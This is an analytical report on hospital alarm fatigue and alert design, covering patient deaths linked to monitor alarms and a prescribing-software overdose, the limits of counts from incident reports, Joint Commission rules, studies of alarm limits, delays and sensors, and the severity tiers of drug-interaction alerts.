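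Within a day, the hospital had disabled the off setting on all of its monitors, about 1,100 in total. It later assigned nurses to watch the central screens, installed more speakers and hallway signs, and set the default alarm volume to 50% and the minimum to 10%. It also changed some default limits to reduce nuisance alarms. But its staff campaign had the slogan "Every Alarm Warrants Action", which is difficult to follow on a ward where nearly all alarms need no response. The hospital settled with the man's family for $850,000, according to CBS News' *Mass. General Settles 'Alarm Fatigue' Death Lawsuit*.

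### An overdose in San Francisco

Pablo Garcia was 16 and had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel inflammation. In July 2013 he went into the University of California, San Francisco's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he was supposed to get a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, with his evening medicines, but received 38½ tablets.

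Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The error began when the doctor typed the dose in milligrams on an order form set to milligrams per kilogram. The software then multiplied the dose by the boy's weight.

An alert warned the doctor about the dose, but the doctor continued with the order. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that the hospital did not let orders go straight from a doctor to a nurse, so the order went to a pharmacist next. The pharmacist also ignored an alert and approved the order.

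A pharmacy robot collected the tablets and sent them to the ward. In *The downsides of automating health care*, the pseudonymous doctor and blogger Skeptical Scalpel (2015) thought that a person counting out the tablets might have questioned the number.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, who had worked at the hospital for ten months, thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Levitt scanned the barcode instead, and the computer confirmed the dose. Levitt thought the boy might be in a research program and gave him the tablets. The Boston broadcaster GBH reported this account of the nurse's decision. Just past midnight, the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

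Alert fatigue explains this case better than the one in Boston, because the doctor and the pharmacist both saw a correct warning and dismissed it. AHRQ attributes the overdose "in large part" to the advice to ignore alerts. Still, the order form had made the error easy, and the alerts were only a safeguard against it. The barcode scan made matters worse. It compared the tablets with the order, which was itself wrong, so the match was no evidence that the dose was safe.

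Removing irrelevant alerts might have made the doctor and the pharmacist more likely to read this one, but it would not have helped the nurse, whose mistake was trusting the computer too much. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

### How many deaths

National counts of alarm-related deaths in the United States come mainly from two collections of reports. Hospitals report serious events to the Joint Commission, mostly voluntarily, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices. The FDA safety bulletin *Show #106, January 2011* (2011) gave the agency's own total for monitor alarms. *Boston Globe* reporter Liz Kowalczyk worked with ECRI to examine manufacturers' reports in the same database and published the results (Kowalczyk, 2011). A later *Globe* article, *FDA working to trim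 hospital ‘alarm fatigue’*, added deaths involving ventilators.

| Count | Period | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRI, in Kowalczyk's 2010 article | 2002–2004 | 237 | Alarm-related deaths in FDA reports |
| FDA | 2005–2008 | 566 | Reports of deaths related to alarms on monitoring devices |
| Kowalczyk, with ECRI | January 2005–June 2010 | 216 | Manufacturers' reports to the FDA about patient monitors |
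| The Boston Globe | From 2005 | At least 119 | Incidents involving ventilator alarms |
| The Joint Commission | January 2009–June 2012 | 80 | Events reported to the Commission, all kinds of alarm |

The Joint Commission's 2013 safety notice gives different dates for the 566 deaths, January 2005 to June 2010. The dates in the table are almost certainly right, because they come from an FDA item about an FDA article in the journal *Nursing2009*, and an article published in 2009 could not have included deaths from 2010. The press release issued with the notice (Joint Commission, 2013) also refers to more than 560 deaths over "a recent four-year period". ECRI gives January 2005 to June 2010 as the period for the *Globe*'s count of 216 manufacturers' reports, so the notice probably combined the total from one count with the dates of the other.

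Even with the right dates, the counts do not agree, although all three come from the same database. The FDA's figure works out at about 142 deaths a year, the *Globe*'s at 39 and ECRI's earlier one at 79. The searches evidently differed in which devices and reports they included. The FDA also counted reports, and one death can produce more than one, for example if the hospital and the manufacturer each file one. The three figures are therefore not evidence that deaths rose and then fell.

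These counts are all more than a decade old. AHRQ's primer on alert fatigue, last reviewed in 2024, still cites the *Globe*'s figure.

### What went wrong in the reported deaths

Kowalczyk's breakdown of the 216 cases doesn't support AHRQ's description of the deaths the *Globe* reported as the result of failing to heed alarms properly. In 40 cases the alarm did not sound, usually because staff had not programmed the monitor properly or turned it on. In nearly 100, the manufacturer could not determine what had happened or was still investigating. In 25, staff had silenced the alarm, sometimes by accident. In another 49, the hospital said there had been no warning, but the monitor's log showed that it had worked, often with the volume too low to hear. Hospital staff said that in eight cases the problem had not delayed care.

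Manufacturers found a malfunction or a design flaw in only eight cases. That figure may be too low, because they were investigating their own products and may not have counted an easily overlooked off switch as a flaw.

Some of the deaths fit the usual picture of alarm fatigue. At one hospital, a monitor gave at least 19 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms over nearly two hours, and staff temporarily silenced them at the central station without giving the patient the needed treatment. In another case, from the Joint Commission's notice, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care in the summer of 2010 with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate rose and his oxygen fell, and alarms sounded for about an hour before staff responded to a critical alarm indicating that he had stopped breathing. He had irreversible brain damage and died several days later, when doctors withdrew life support.

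Of the 98 alarm-related events in the Joint Commission's database, 80 resulted in death, 13 in permanent loss of function, and 5 in extra care or a longer stay. Someone had inappropriately turned off the alarm in 36 events. The alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21.

One event can have several of these causes, so adding their counts can count the same event twice. UCSF's *Battling Alarm Fatigue* (2013), citing the *Washington Post*, states that alarms were turned off or not audible in more than 60% of the cases. That figure appears to be 36 plus 25, divided by 98. If the 25 events were all among the 36, the true share would be 37%. The Joint Commission's notice also calls alarm fatigue "the most common contributing factor", but lists it separately, among causes for which it gives no numbers.

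Pennsylvania's records are more detailed. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) reports 35 alarm-related deaths in the state's reporting system from June 2004 to December 2010.

| What went wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment not connected to the patient | 14 |
| Patient unmonitored around a diagnostic test or transfer | 6 |
| Inadequate response to an alarm | 6 |
| Alarm silenced | 4 |
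| Equipment failure | 4 |
| Unknown staff failure | 1 |

In the 20 deaths in the first two rows, the main problem was that nobody was monitoring the patient. In four of the six deaths with an inadequate response, the nurse was busy with another patient, which suggests a lack of time. Only one of the six reports mentioned desensitization, in a case where a ventilator alarm sounded while a team was in the room and the team seemed slow to react.

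These categories depend a good deal on who assigns them and when. Seven months before Lacker's article, the *Globe* published an ECRI analysis of Pennsylvania's 35 deaths, and Lacker was the analyst it quoted. That analysis attributed nine of the deaths to alarm fatigue, a category that does not appear in the later article.

### When staff miss the quieter alarm

The Boston Globe's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* (2011) describes several deaths in which staff failed to deal with a technical alarm and the monitor then could not detect the emergency. Response times to crisis alarms would not reveal this kind of failure.

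In January 2007, a heart monitor at UMass Memorial Medical Center signaled for about 75 minutes that it needed a new battery. Nobody replaced the battery before it ran out, so no crisis alarm sounded when the patient's heart failed. At MetroWest Medical Center in 2006, a nurse found a man without a pulse nearly three hours after the monitor cables had slipped off his chest. Someone had silenced the alarm for the loose cables without reattaching them. At least six of the 11 deaths involved loose electrodes, low batteries or other equipment faults.

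Such alarms seem unimportant because the patient is usually fine when they start. Under the Philadelphia definition, a nurse who ignored the battery warning for 75 minutes would not have missed an actionable alarm. The definition is reasonable for a study of responses to changes in a patient's condition, but a hospital that used it to decide which alarms to silence could endanger patients by silencing warnings like this one.

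Some deaths on the *Globe*'s list were not caused by alarm fatigue. At Tobey Hospital in 2008, a monitor displayed a flat line for more than two hours because its battery had died, and the patient's heart later stopped. Kowalczyk reported in an earlier investigation that the system had no audible alarm for a dying battery at the time. In another case, nurses confused two patients' monitors, and doctors gave a man a strong drug for another patient's heart rhythm.

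### What death reports can show

Reports like these can show how things go wrong. Six months before the Boston death, the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Alarms on bedside physiological monitors* (2009) warned veterans' hospitals about deaths and close calls in which alarms were off or inaudible. One intensive care patient's heart had stopped after the central monitoring station failed on a night shift, and nobody outside the room could hear the bedside alarm. A few reports were enough to identify the hazard, and hospitals could respond by checking their monitors.

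The reports are much less useful for estimating how many patients die. The Joint Commission warns that its database contains only a small proportion of events and cannot show how common they are or whether they are increasing. The FDA's collection depends less on voluntary reports, since manufacturers have to investigate deaths that hospitals report to them. Manufacturers filed 95% of the roughly 326,000 device reports that the FDA received in 2006. But someone at the hospital must first realize that an alarm was involved and report it, so a death that looks like the natural end of a serious illness may never be reported.

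Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. *Promoting Safe Use of Medical Devices* puts the FDA's total for all device problems at 69,959 reports in 2000 and 540,204 in 2009. With nearly eight times as many reports overall, the number of alarm deaths in the database could rise even if hospitals were becoming safer.

None of the counts has a denominator, such as the number of days patients spent on monitors. Hospitals expanded monitoring from intensive care to ordinary wards during these years, so more deaths among monitored patients would not necessarily mean that each patient faced a higher risk. The counts also leave out patients whom an alarm saved.

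A faster response might not have prevented every death that a report links to an alarm. Many of the Pennsylvania patients were elderly and extremely ill, and Lacker told the *Globe* that some of the deaths were probably preventable, "but we don't know for sure". The number of preventable deaths could be lower than the reported number, because some patients would have died anyway, or higher, because many cases go unreported.

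### From advice to requirements

The Joint Commission had tried to address alarm problems before the Boston death. In 2002 it warned hospitals after reviewing 23 cases in which patients died or fell into a coma after ventilator problems. In 65% of the cases, staff had not responded to an alarm, had set it wrongly or had not heard it. The Commission added alarm safety to its National Patient Safety Goals in 2004, then removed it the following year because hospital visits suggested that the problem was largely solved. Kowalczyk's 2011 investigation reports that the Commission's executives later considered those first efforts inadequate.

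In October 2011, AAMI, the FDA, the Joint Commission and two other organizations held an alarm summit for about 300 people. Its report, AAMI's *Clinical Alarms* (2011), set the goal that by 2017 no patient would be harmed by an alarm problem.

The Joint Commission issued a Sentinel Event Alert on alarm safety in April 2013. It recommended that hospitals list the devices with alarms in high-risk areas, set suitable default limits, and specify when staff should adjust them for a particular patient. It also recommended staff training, regular equipment checks, and tests of whether people could hear critical alarms. Accredited hospitals were expected to consider this advice. Alarm safety became a National Patient Safety Goal again in 2014.

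The current requirement is in The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026. It has two parts. A hospital must identify its most important alarms, taking into account:

- the views of medical staff and clinical departments
- the risk to patients if an alarm malfunctions or nobody attends to it
- whether the alarm is needed or only adds to noise and fatigue
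- the hospital's own record of incidents
- published guidelines and good practice

The hospital must then have written policies for managing those alarms. The policies must cover appropriate settings, when staff may disable an alarm or change its limits, and who has the authority to set limits, change them or turn them off. They must also cover how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and how the hospital checks that each alarm has the right settings, works and can be noticed.

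Several of these points match what went wrong in Boston, where nobody knew who had turned off the crisis alarm and staff did not know it could be turned off. The hospital removed the off switch, which is stronger protection than a policy on who may use it. The alarm requirement sets no maximum number of alarms and no time limit for answering them. It also does not mention prescribing alerts, so it would not have addressed the San Francisco overdose. AHRQ notes that the Joint Commission issued a separate notice in 2015 about the safety of information technology.

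The rules apply to hospitals, but the manufacturer designed the off switch. After the Boston death, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, asked why a company would make a monitor whose critical alarm staff could turn off. An industry working group considered preventing this but rejected the idea because clinicians objected. Mike Mancuso of Philips, which led the group, argued that staff need to be able to quiet an alarm while they treat the patient. That is a good reason to include a pause button, which many monitors already had instead of an off switch, but not to let staff turn the alarm off indefinitely.

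The death counts cannot show whether any of these rules saved lives. The counts mostly predate the 2014 goal, and the Joint Commission's warning about trends would apply equally to a later fall in reports. Comparing hospitals is also difficult, because the goal applied to accredited hospitals across the country at once and left few similar hospitals outside it. Hospitals changed their alarm practices at different times, so a more convincing study would compare deaths and delayed rescues per day of monitoring before and after each change. Checking that a hospital has written its policies is far easier, but the Joint Commission also relied on hospital visits in 2005 and concluded too early that the problem was largely solved.

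## Changing alarm limits, delays and sensors

The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a policy on alarm settings but lets them choose the values. Changing the default settings is easy and can remove most of a unit's alarms. Finding out which patients staff will reach later as a result is much harder, and few studies have been large enough to show this.

### Wider limits and a delay

Widening a limit means moving it further from normal, for example lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80%, so that small changes don't set off the alarm. An alarm delay prevents alarms for brief changes, because the reading has to stay outside its limit for a set time before the alarm sounds.

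McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring*, estimated the effect of changing alarm limits and delays, using more than 150,000 hours of general-ward readings from 4,744 stays at a New England hospital. The monitors had stored a reading every second, so the researchers could calculate how many alarms any combination of limit and delay would have produced.

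Suppose a ward has 1,000 oxygen alarms with a limit of 88% and no delay. Lowering the limit to 80% removes 88% of them, leaving 120. Adding a 15-second delay removes 71% of those, leaving about 35. This matches the paper's alarm rates, which fell from 74.1 to 2.5 per day of monitoring, or 34 for every 1,000 original alarms. (The paper's main text gives the 71% reduction for the 88% limit, but the rates fit it only at the 80% limit.) The delay alone would leave about 360 of the 1,000 alarms, because roughly that many lasted at least 15 seconds.

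The researchers also estimated how many alarms one nurse would hear in a 12-hour shift from five assigned patients and five neighboring ones. With an oxygen limit of 88%, pulse limits of 50 and 140 and no delay, the total would be about 185. Lowering the oxygen limit to 80% and delaying all the alarms by 15 seconds would reduce that to 10.

These are retrospective estimates, and no nurse worked with the changed settings. The researchers excluded patients whose limits staff had altered. This removed about 30% of stays from the oxygen analysis, possibly including those of many patients with the most alarms. They also did not check which alarms needed action or what happened to the patients. One author consults for Masimo, which makes the monitors, and a consulting agreement between the company and the hospital partly supported the work.

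### Which patients staff would reach later

If a patient stops breathing, the alarm will be delayed by the time it takes the oxygen level to fall from 88% to 80%, plus 15 seconds. This delay is a real drawback, but probably a small one if the level is falling fast.

A patient with worsening pneumonia might have their oxygen saturation fall from 93% to 84% over an afternoon and stay there. If the alarm limit were 80% rather than 88%, no alarm would sound, and somebody would have to notice the drop during a routine check. Similarly, a 15-second delay may suppress every alarm for a patient whose oxygen repeatedly drops for 12 seconds at a time.

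Oxygen alarms would have been active for 30 minutes per day of monitoring with the 88% limit and no delay, and for 52 seconds with the 80% limit and the delay. Many of the 29 minutes of alarms removed may have come from loose sensors or patients whose oxygen is always low, but McGrath and colleagues could not separate these from alarms for patients who were getting worse.

The wider "surveillance" settings are meant to catch severe, sustained deterioration on wards where each nurse has many patients. This seems sensible as long as the ward has another way to find patients who deteriorate more slowly.

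### Randomized and controlled tests of the oxygen limit

In *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) randomly assigned 647 patients in a surgical recovery room to an oxygen alarm limit of 90% or 85%. The 85% limit reduced the number of alarms by 61%, from 1,007 to 395.

It also left more patients short of oxygen. The share whose oxygen saturation stayed at or below 85% for more than a minute rose from 2% to 6% (relative risk 3.10, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 7.28), probably because an alarm at 90% prompted staff to act before the level fell further. Very roughly, one more patient had such an episode for every 50 alarms avoided. The trial shows that some of the removed alarms had been useful, though not that these episodes injured anyone. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman advised against using 85% routinely.

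They calculated that keeping the limit at 90% and adding a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms. No patient in the trial had the delay, so its effect on low oxygen is unknown.

A delay may remove more false alarms than a lower limit does. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1998), in *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*, compared several methods of reducing alarms using recordings from 200 patients after surgery. A limit of 85% and an 18-second delay each removed about 82% of the alarms, but the lower limit removed fewer of the false ones. A possible explanation is that disturbed sensors tend to produce brief readings far below any reasonable limit.

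The reduction predicted from the recordings was 82%, but the same change achieved only 61% in the trial. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of this gap. The recordings were also made with a 90% limit, so staff were already responding at 90%, which prevented some drops to 85%.

The estimate by McGrath and colleagues may also be too high for a ward that uses an 88% limit. Their monitors were set to 80%, so no alarm prompted the nurses to act at 88%. On a ward with an 88% limit, a nurse might give oxygen after the first alarm and prevent the next ten. Such a ward would start with fewer alarms than the estimate assumes, so lowering the limit would eliminate fewer.

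The effect of the same change also varies from place to place. Johns Hopkins Hospital lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% on a step-down unit (for patients who need less than intensive care) and had 63% fewer oxygen alarms, according to *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance*. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated a 30% reduction for the same change and described that as a hypothetical maximum.

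In *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, Mammone (2014) ran a controlled test in two neuroscience intensive care units at UCSF. One unit lowered its oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds, while the other changed nothing. Oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 per patient per hour in the first unit and rose from 0.81 to 0.90 in the second. Mammone calls this a randomized trial, but with only one unit in each group, other differences between the units could explain the result.

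The nurses may hardly have noticed the improvement, because oxygen alarms were a small share of all audible alarms. The overall rate fell only from 6.73 to 6.25 per patient per hour, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Delays can work for other alarms too. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, observed 1,214 alarms over 200 hours. They calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed about two thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no useful response, but they did not test the delay in a trial either.

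A delay that is safe for an oxygen alarm may be too long for an alarm that signals a stopped heart. Recommendations collected in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025) limit delays to 10 seconds for heart-rhythm alarms and allow 15 to 30 seconds for others.

### Limits fitted to the patient

Some patients need their own alarm limits. The UCSF patient with atrial fibrillation had an average heart rate just above the limit, so raising the limit for that patient alone would have prevented thousands of alarms.

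One recommendation is to set limits 20% to 30% above and below the patient's own average. At 20%, a patient averaging 130 beats a minute would have limits of 104 and 156. A patient averaging 75 would have limits of 60 and 90, and could set off the alarm by walking to the bathroom. The formula can therefore add alarms for patients who had few before.

A nurse who fits the limits to a patient may also mistake a new problem for what is normal for that patient. If a patient's heart rate has climbed all morning because of internal bleeding, raising the limit will stop the alarm while the bleeding continues. The nurse also needs to recheck the limits as the patient recovers, but may be too busy to do it.

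Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that reminds nurses to adjust alarm limits. A prompt appeared on the bedside screen when staff had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or the reading had been outside its limit for more than 20% of that time. The nurse could then change the limit or close the window.

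In a 56-bed intensive care unit at Yale New Haven Hospital, the alarms that the software covered fell by only 4.7%. Heart-rate alarms fell by 9.3%, breathing alarms by 11.8% and arterial-pressure alarms by 15.9%, while oxygen alarms did not change. The study had no comparison unit, and the research team included staff from Philips, which makes the software.

Copying another hospital's settings does not guarantee a similar alarm rate. The unit had already adopted the 88% oxygen limit and 15-second delay that Mammone tested, but it still had about 1.1 oxygen alarms per bed per hour, nearly four times the rate at UCSF.

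Bonafide and colleagues (2018) ran a cluster-randomized trial in Philadelphia, assigning whole units rather than individual patients. Staff on the intervention units held short safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms and how to reduce those alarms. Those patients had fewer alarms afterward, but alarm rates for whole units did not improve compared with the control units. A few discussions may not affect a unit's total if many of its patients have frequent alarms or if those patients change often.

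### Duplicate alarms

Two alarms can report the same event. The UCSF patient's atrial fibrillation, for example, set off one alarm for the rhythm and another for the fast heart rate it caused. A monitor can also measure heart rate from both the chest electrodes and the oxygen clip, and sound a separate alarm for each.

Switching off one of two duplicate heart rate alarms removes little protection while both sensors work. But if the ECG electrodes come loose, the pulse reading from the pulse oximeter clip may be the only warning of a dangerously slow heart rate. Silencing the duplicate only while the other signal is good would be safer than turning it off permanently.

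The effect of removing duplicate alarms on its own is unclear. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, includes eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, published up to early 2015, and lists none that tested this change separately.

### Fresh electrodes and new wires

Replacing electrodes and cleaning the skin should improve the signal and prevent false alarms without hiding any real event, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2013 study by Cvach and colleagues, described by Paine and colleagues, alarms per bed fell 46% after daily electrode changes began, but the study had no control group and no statistical test.

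At UCSF, Mammone combined the oxygen changes with daily skin preparation and high-quality electrodes. Nurses followed the routine about 85% of the time. There was no drop in alarms for lost ECG signals, in critical rhythm alarms, or in the share of critical rhythm alarms that were false. Two patients developed skin problems.

Messages about electrical interference fell by 27% on the unit with the new electrodes and by 30% on the control unit. Without a control unit, researchers could easily have credited the electrodes with the drop. The result fits the earlier UCSF finding that the signal was poor in fewer than one in ten false rhythm alarms.

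Disposable ECG wires may reduce alarms caused by loose connections. Albert and colleagues (2015) compared them with reusable wires in a cluster-randomized trial that Paine and colleagues reviewed. The disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for lost signals but about as many for interference. Hospitals can adopt them with little risk, though many false alarms will remain.

### Monitoring fewer patients

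Hospitals can reduce alarms by using monitors less. Paine and colleagues cite a project in which Dressler and colleagues required doctors to give a reason for ordering heart monitoring, with a default duration based on national guidelines. Monitor use fell immediately and stayed lower. Schondelmeyer and colleagues reduced continuous oxygen monitoring in children with asthma and bronchiolitis by training staff and setting criteria for stopping.

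The danger is that a patient will deteriorate unnoticed, as happened in many of the alarm-related deaths in Pennsylvania. McGrath and colleagues cite research in which patients whose cardiac arrest was monitored or witnessed were 2.4 times as likely to survive to discharge. Some of that difference may come from which patients hospitals choose to monitor.

Their hospital does the opposite and monitors nearly every patient on its general wards, with wide limits. When it introduced this on one ward, emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Taenzer and colleagues (2010), whose study appears in the review by Paine and colleagues, compared the ward with other wards over the same period. The result supports monitoring more patients with wide limits, but it does not show that wide limits are as safe as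 narrow ones, because the ward introduced universal monitoring and wide limits together.

A hospital therefore has to choose between watching a few patients closely and watching many only for severe problems. Stopping monitoring makes most sense for patients at very low risk, who gain little from either kind of monitoring.

### Hospital projects that combined several changes

*Monitor alarm fatigue* (Graham and Cvach, 2010) describes a project on a medical progressive care unit, which provides a level of care between intensive care and an ordinary ward. Staff changed the default alarm settings, trained nurses to set limits for each patient and made critical alarms easier to hear. Critical monitor alarms fell by 43%. Paine and colleagues note that Graham and Cvach reported no statistical tests or safety outcomes.

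Alarms fell more sharply on a 24-bed heart unit at Boston Medical Center, in a study that Whalen and colleagues published in 2014. Fox News (2015) reported a drop from 88,000 to 10,000 alarms a week, or from about 520 to 60 per bed per day. The hospital then extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, where the weekly total fell from 1 million to 400,000. This 60% drop was smaller than the 89% drop on the first unit.

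Staff at the hospital had found that monitors gave only a lower-priority warning before some life-threatening heart rhythms, according to *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014). They upgraded warnings to crisis alarms, which require immediate action, and nurses adjusted the settings for individual patients. The unit also removed many lower-level alarms that needed no immediate response. Upgrading warnings could have helped the patient at Massachusetts General Hospital who died after a slowing heart set off only a warning.

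On a children's ward in Cincinnati, Dandoy and colleagues reduced alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day. They changed the limits and delays, replaced electrodes daily and regularly reviewed whether each child still needed a monitor. In *Standardized Approach Markedly Reduces Cardiac Monitor Alarms*, Dandoy explained that the daily electrode change was the main obstacle until staff combined it with the daily bath. The time nurses spent dealing with alarms fell from 20–25 minutes per shift to 10.

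None of these projects can show how much each change contributed. Quieter monitors may also not be enough to relieve staff. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed default alarm settings and trained nurses in a transplant and heart intensive care unit. They concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that these steps did not do enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

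### Alarm counts, response times and harm

Most of this research measures success by the number of alarms. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight intervention studies and list none of them as measuring response times. PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* quotes James Piepenbrink, the hospital's head of clinical engineering, as saying that staff had a "greater response to alerts" after the change. Piepenbrink co-wrote the published study, and his remark was an impression rather than a timed comparison. The hospital project described earlier that did time responses found no improvement after a 70% reduction in alarms.

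| Study | Change in alarms | What researchers checked for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, recovery room | 61% fewer | Time with low oxygen; more patients had long episodes |
| Mammone, intensive care | 65% fewer oxygen alarms | Arrests and breathing emergencies; 6 before, 3 after |
| Ruppel and colleagues, intensive care | 4.7% fewer targeted alarms | Deaths and resuscitations; none linked to alarms |
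| Whalen and colleagues, Boston | 89% fewer audible alarms | Adverse events; no increase |
| Dandoy and colleagues, Cincinnati | 78% fewer | Missed deteriorations; none found |
| Albert and colleagues, disposable wires | 29% fewer lost-signal alarms | Adverse outcomes; none found |
| Graham and Cvach, progressive care | 43% fewer critical alarms | No safety outcomes reported |

Most of these studies found no harm, but this is weak evidence of safety. Mammone concluded that the new oxygen settings were safe after counting four cardiac or respiratory arrests in the six months before the change and two in the six months after. With numbers that small, the study would probably have missed even a doubling of the arrest rate.

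To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in arrests, researchers would need about 23 arrests before the change and 46 after it. At four arrests every six months, the period before the change would alone take nearly three years. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 35 years for each period. A single unit therefore can't answer the question by counting arrests, so hospitals would have to pool their data.

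Ruppel and colleagues found no alarm-related adverse events among 659 patients after introducing their software. This suggests that such harm is not very common, but the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about one patient in 220. The finding also depends on reviewers recognizing when an alarm setting contributed to a death.

The recovery-room trial could detect a downside because it measured something much more common than death. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a similar safety measure in a project at the Mayo Clinic. While testing new limits, delays and sensors, the team tracked the percentage of time that babies' oxygen saturation stayed between 90% and 95%. If babies began spending more time outside that range, staff could reverse the change without waiting for a difference in deaths. Other units could do the same with readings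 their monitors already store, though time with low oxygen is only an indirect measure of injury.

### When limits are too low

ECRI ranked alarm hazards as the top health technology hazard every year from 2012 to 2015, and hospitals had good reason to quiet their monitors. But ECRI has since warned about alarms that may not sound at all. Its *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* ranks "dangerously low default alarm limits on anesthesia units" sixth among ten hazards for 2025.

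Advisory Board (2024) reports concern about default limits set at zero or at similarly unsafe low values. If a reading can't go below zero, an alarm with a lower limit of zero will never sound. For example, a low airway pressure alarm set to zero would stay silent when a breathing tube came loose.

The defaults take effect whenever a new surgical case begins, as TechNation explains, so one bad setting can affect every patient who has surgery with that machine. Staff may also take longer to notice it than an overly tight limit, which annoys them every day. ECRI's warning gives hospitals a reason to test that each alarm still sounds after they change its default. It is not evidence that an 80% oxygen limit is unsafe, because the announcement gives no number of injuries and anesthesia units are different from ward monitors.

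## Sorting and removing drug-interaction alerts by severity

Staff can reduce a bedside monitor's alarms by adjusting its limits, but drug-interaction alerts have no such limits because they depend on whether two drugs match an entry in the knowledge base. A hospital that wants fewer of these alerts has to delete entries, change their severity ratings, or change how the software handles each rating. Each option depends on someone's judgment of how dangerous a pair of drugs is, which is often based on weak evidence.

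### How a pair of drugs gets its rating

For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013), Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues reviewed 20 years of literature and then consulted 15 experts, including representatives of five companies that sell knowledge bases. The experts thought five things mattered most: how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, what the clinician would have to do about it, which patients are most at risk, and how good the evidence is.

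Likelihood is harder to judge than severity, because it depends on the dose, the route, the timing and the patient. For example, the antifungal itraconazole interacts with some acid-reducing drugs when the patient takes it as a capsule but not as a solution.

Randomized trials are the best evidence for an interaction, and case reports are among the weakest. Trials rarely cover every drug in a class, so editors often extend a finding about one drug to its relatives. The companies told the panel that they also have to rely on package inserts, the information manufacturers supply with their drugs, even though inserts can be inaccurate, out of date and different between countries. Inserts also tend to list too many interactions and seldom give dose limits for particular pairs. Phansalkar and colleagues cite an analysis of statins (cholesterol drugs) that found that using dose limits from published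 research instead of the inserts could reduce alerts by 55%.

Companies also have a legal reason to include doubtful drug pairs, because they may be sued if they leave out an interaction that later injures a patient. Doctors, rather than the companies, have to dismiss the alerts that hardly ever matter. Concern about liability has slowed attempts to agree on a standard set of alerts, according to AHRQ's summary of *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and Bell, 2012).

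In the Netherlands, a working group of pharmacists maintains the G-standard, a national knowledge base that most hospitals use. The group rates each drug pair separately for severity and for evidence, and gives advice on what to do (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*). Hospitals can therefore distinguish a dangerous, well-documented interaction from one that would be dangerous but is poorly documented.

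### Where knowledge bases disagree

Knowledge bases use different severity labels. The US Department of Veterans Affairs classed interactions as "critical" or "significant", while First Databank, a large American supplier, used "contraindicated", "severe" and "moderate". Some companies define their levels clearly, but doctors seldom see the definitions. Phansalkar's panel reported that different knowledge bases list few of the same drug pairs as clinically significant, and that experts within one hospital often disagree too.

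In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital moved from its own software to a commercial system and replaced the small list of interactions its staff had built over two decades with First Databank's list, almost unedited. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts after Conversion* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that interruptive interaction alerts for outpatients rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Yet the much longer list did not seem to include everything on the short one. The old software had blocked doctors from prescribing eplerenone with spironolactone, two similar heart drugs that both raise potassium, but the paper's comparison lists no matching alert in the new system.

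Experts mostly agree about the worst interactions and the most trivial ones, so the disputes are mainly about the large group in between.

### What a severity tier changes

An alert's severity tier determines how it behaves. Brigham's old software had three tiers, and a drug pair could also be left off the list.

| Treatment of the pair | What the doctor sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A red box; the doctor must give up one of the drugs | Phenelzine and dextroamphetamine, which can raise blood pressure dangerously |
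| Interruption with a reason | A yellow box; the doctor can continue after giving a reason | Clarithromycin and digoxin, which can cause digoxin poisoning |
| Passive display | A line of text on the ordering screen; no response needed | Warfarin and simvastatin, which may increase warfarin's effect |
| No display | Nothing | Any pair that is not on the list |

The commercial system also had three tiers, but they differed only in color, icon and label. Every alert interrupted the doctor, none blocked the order, and giving a reason was optional, so a doctor could dismiss an alert for a potentially fatal combination the same way as one for a minor interaction.

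### Comparing tiered and untiered alerts

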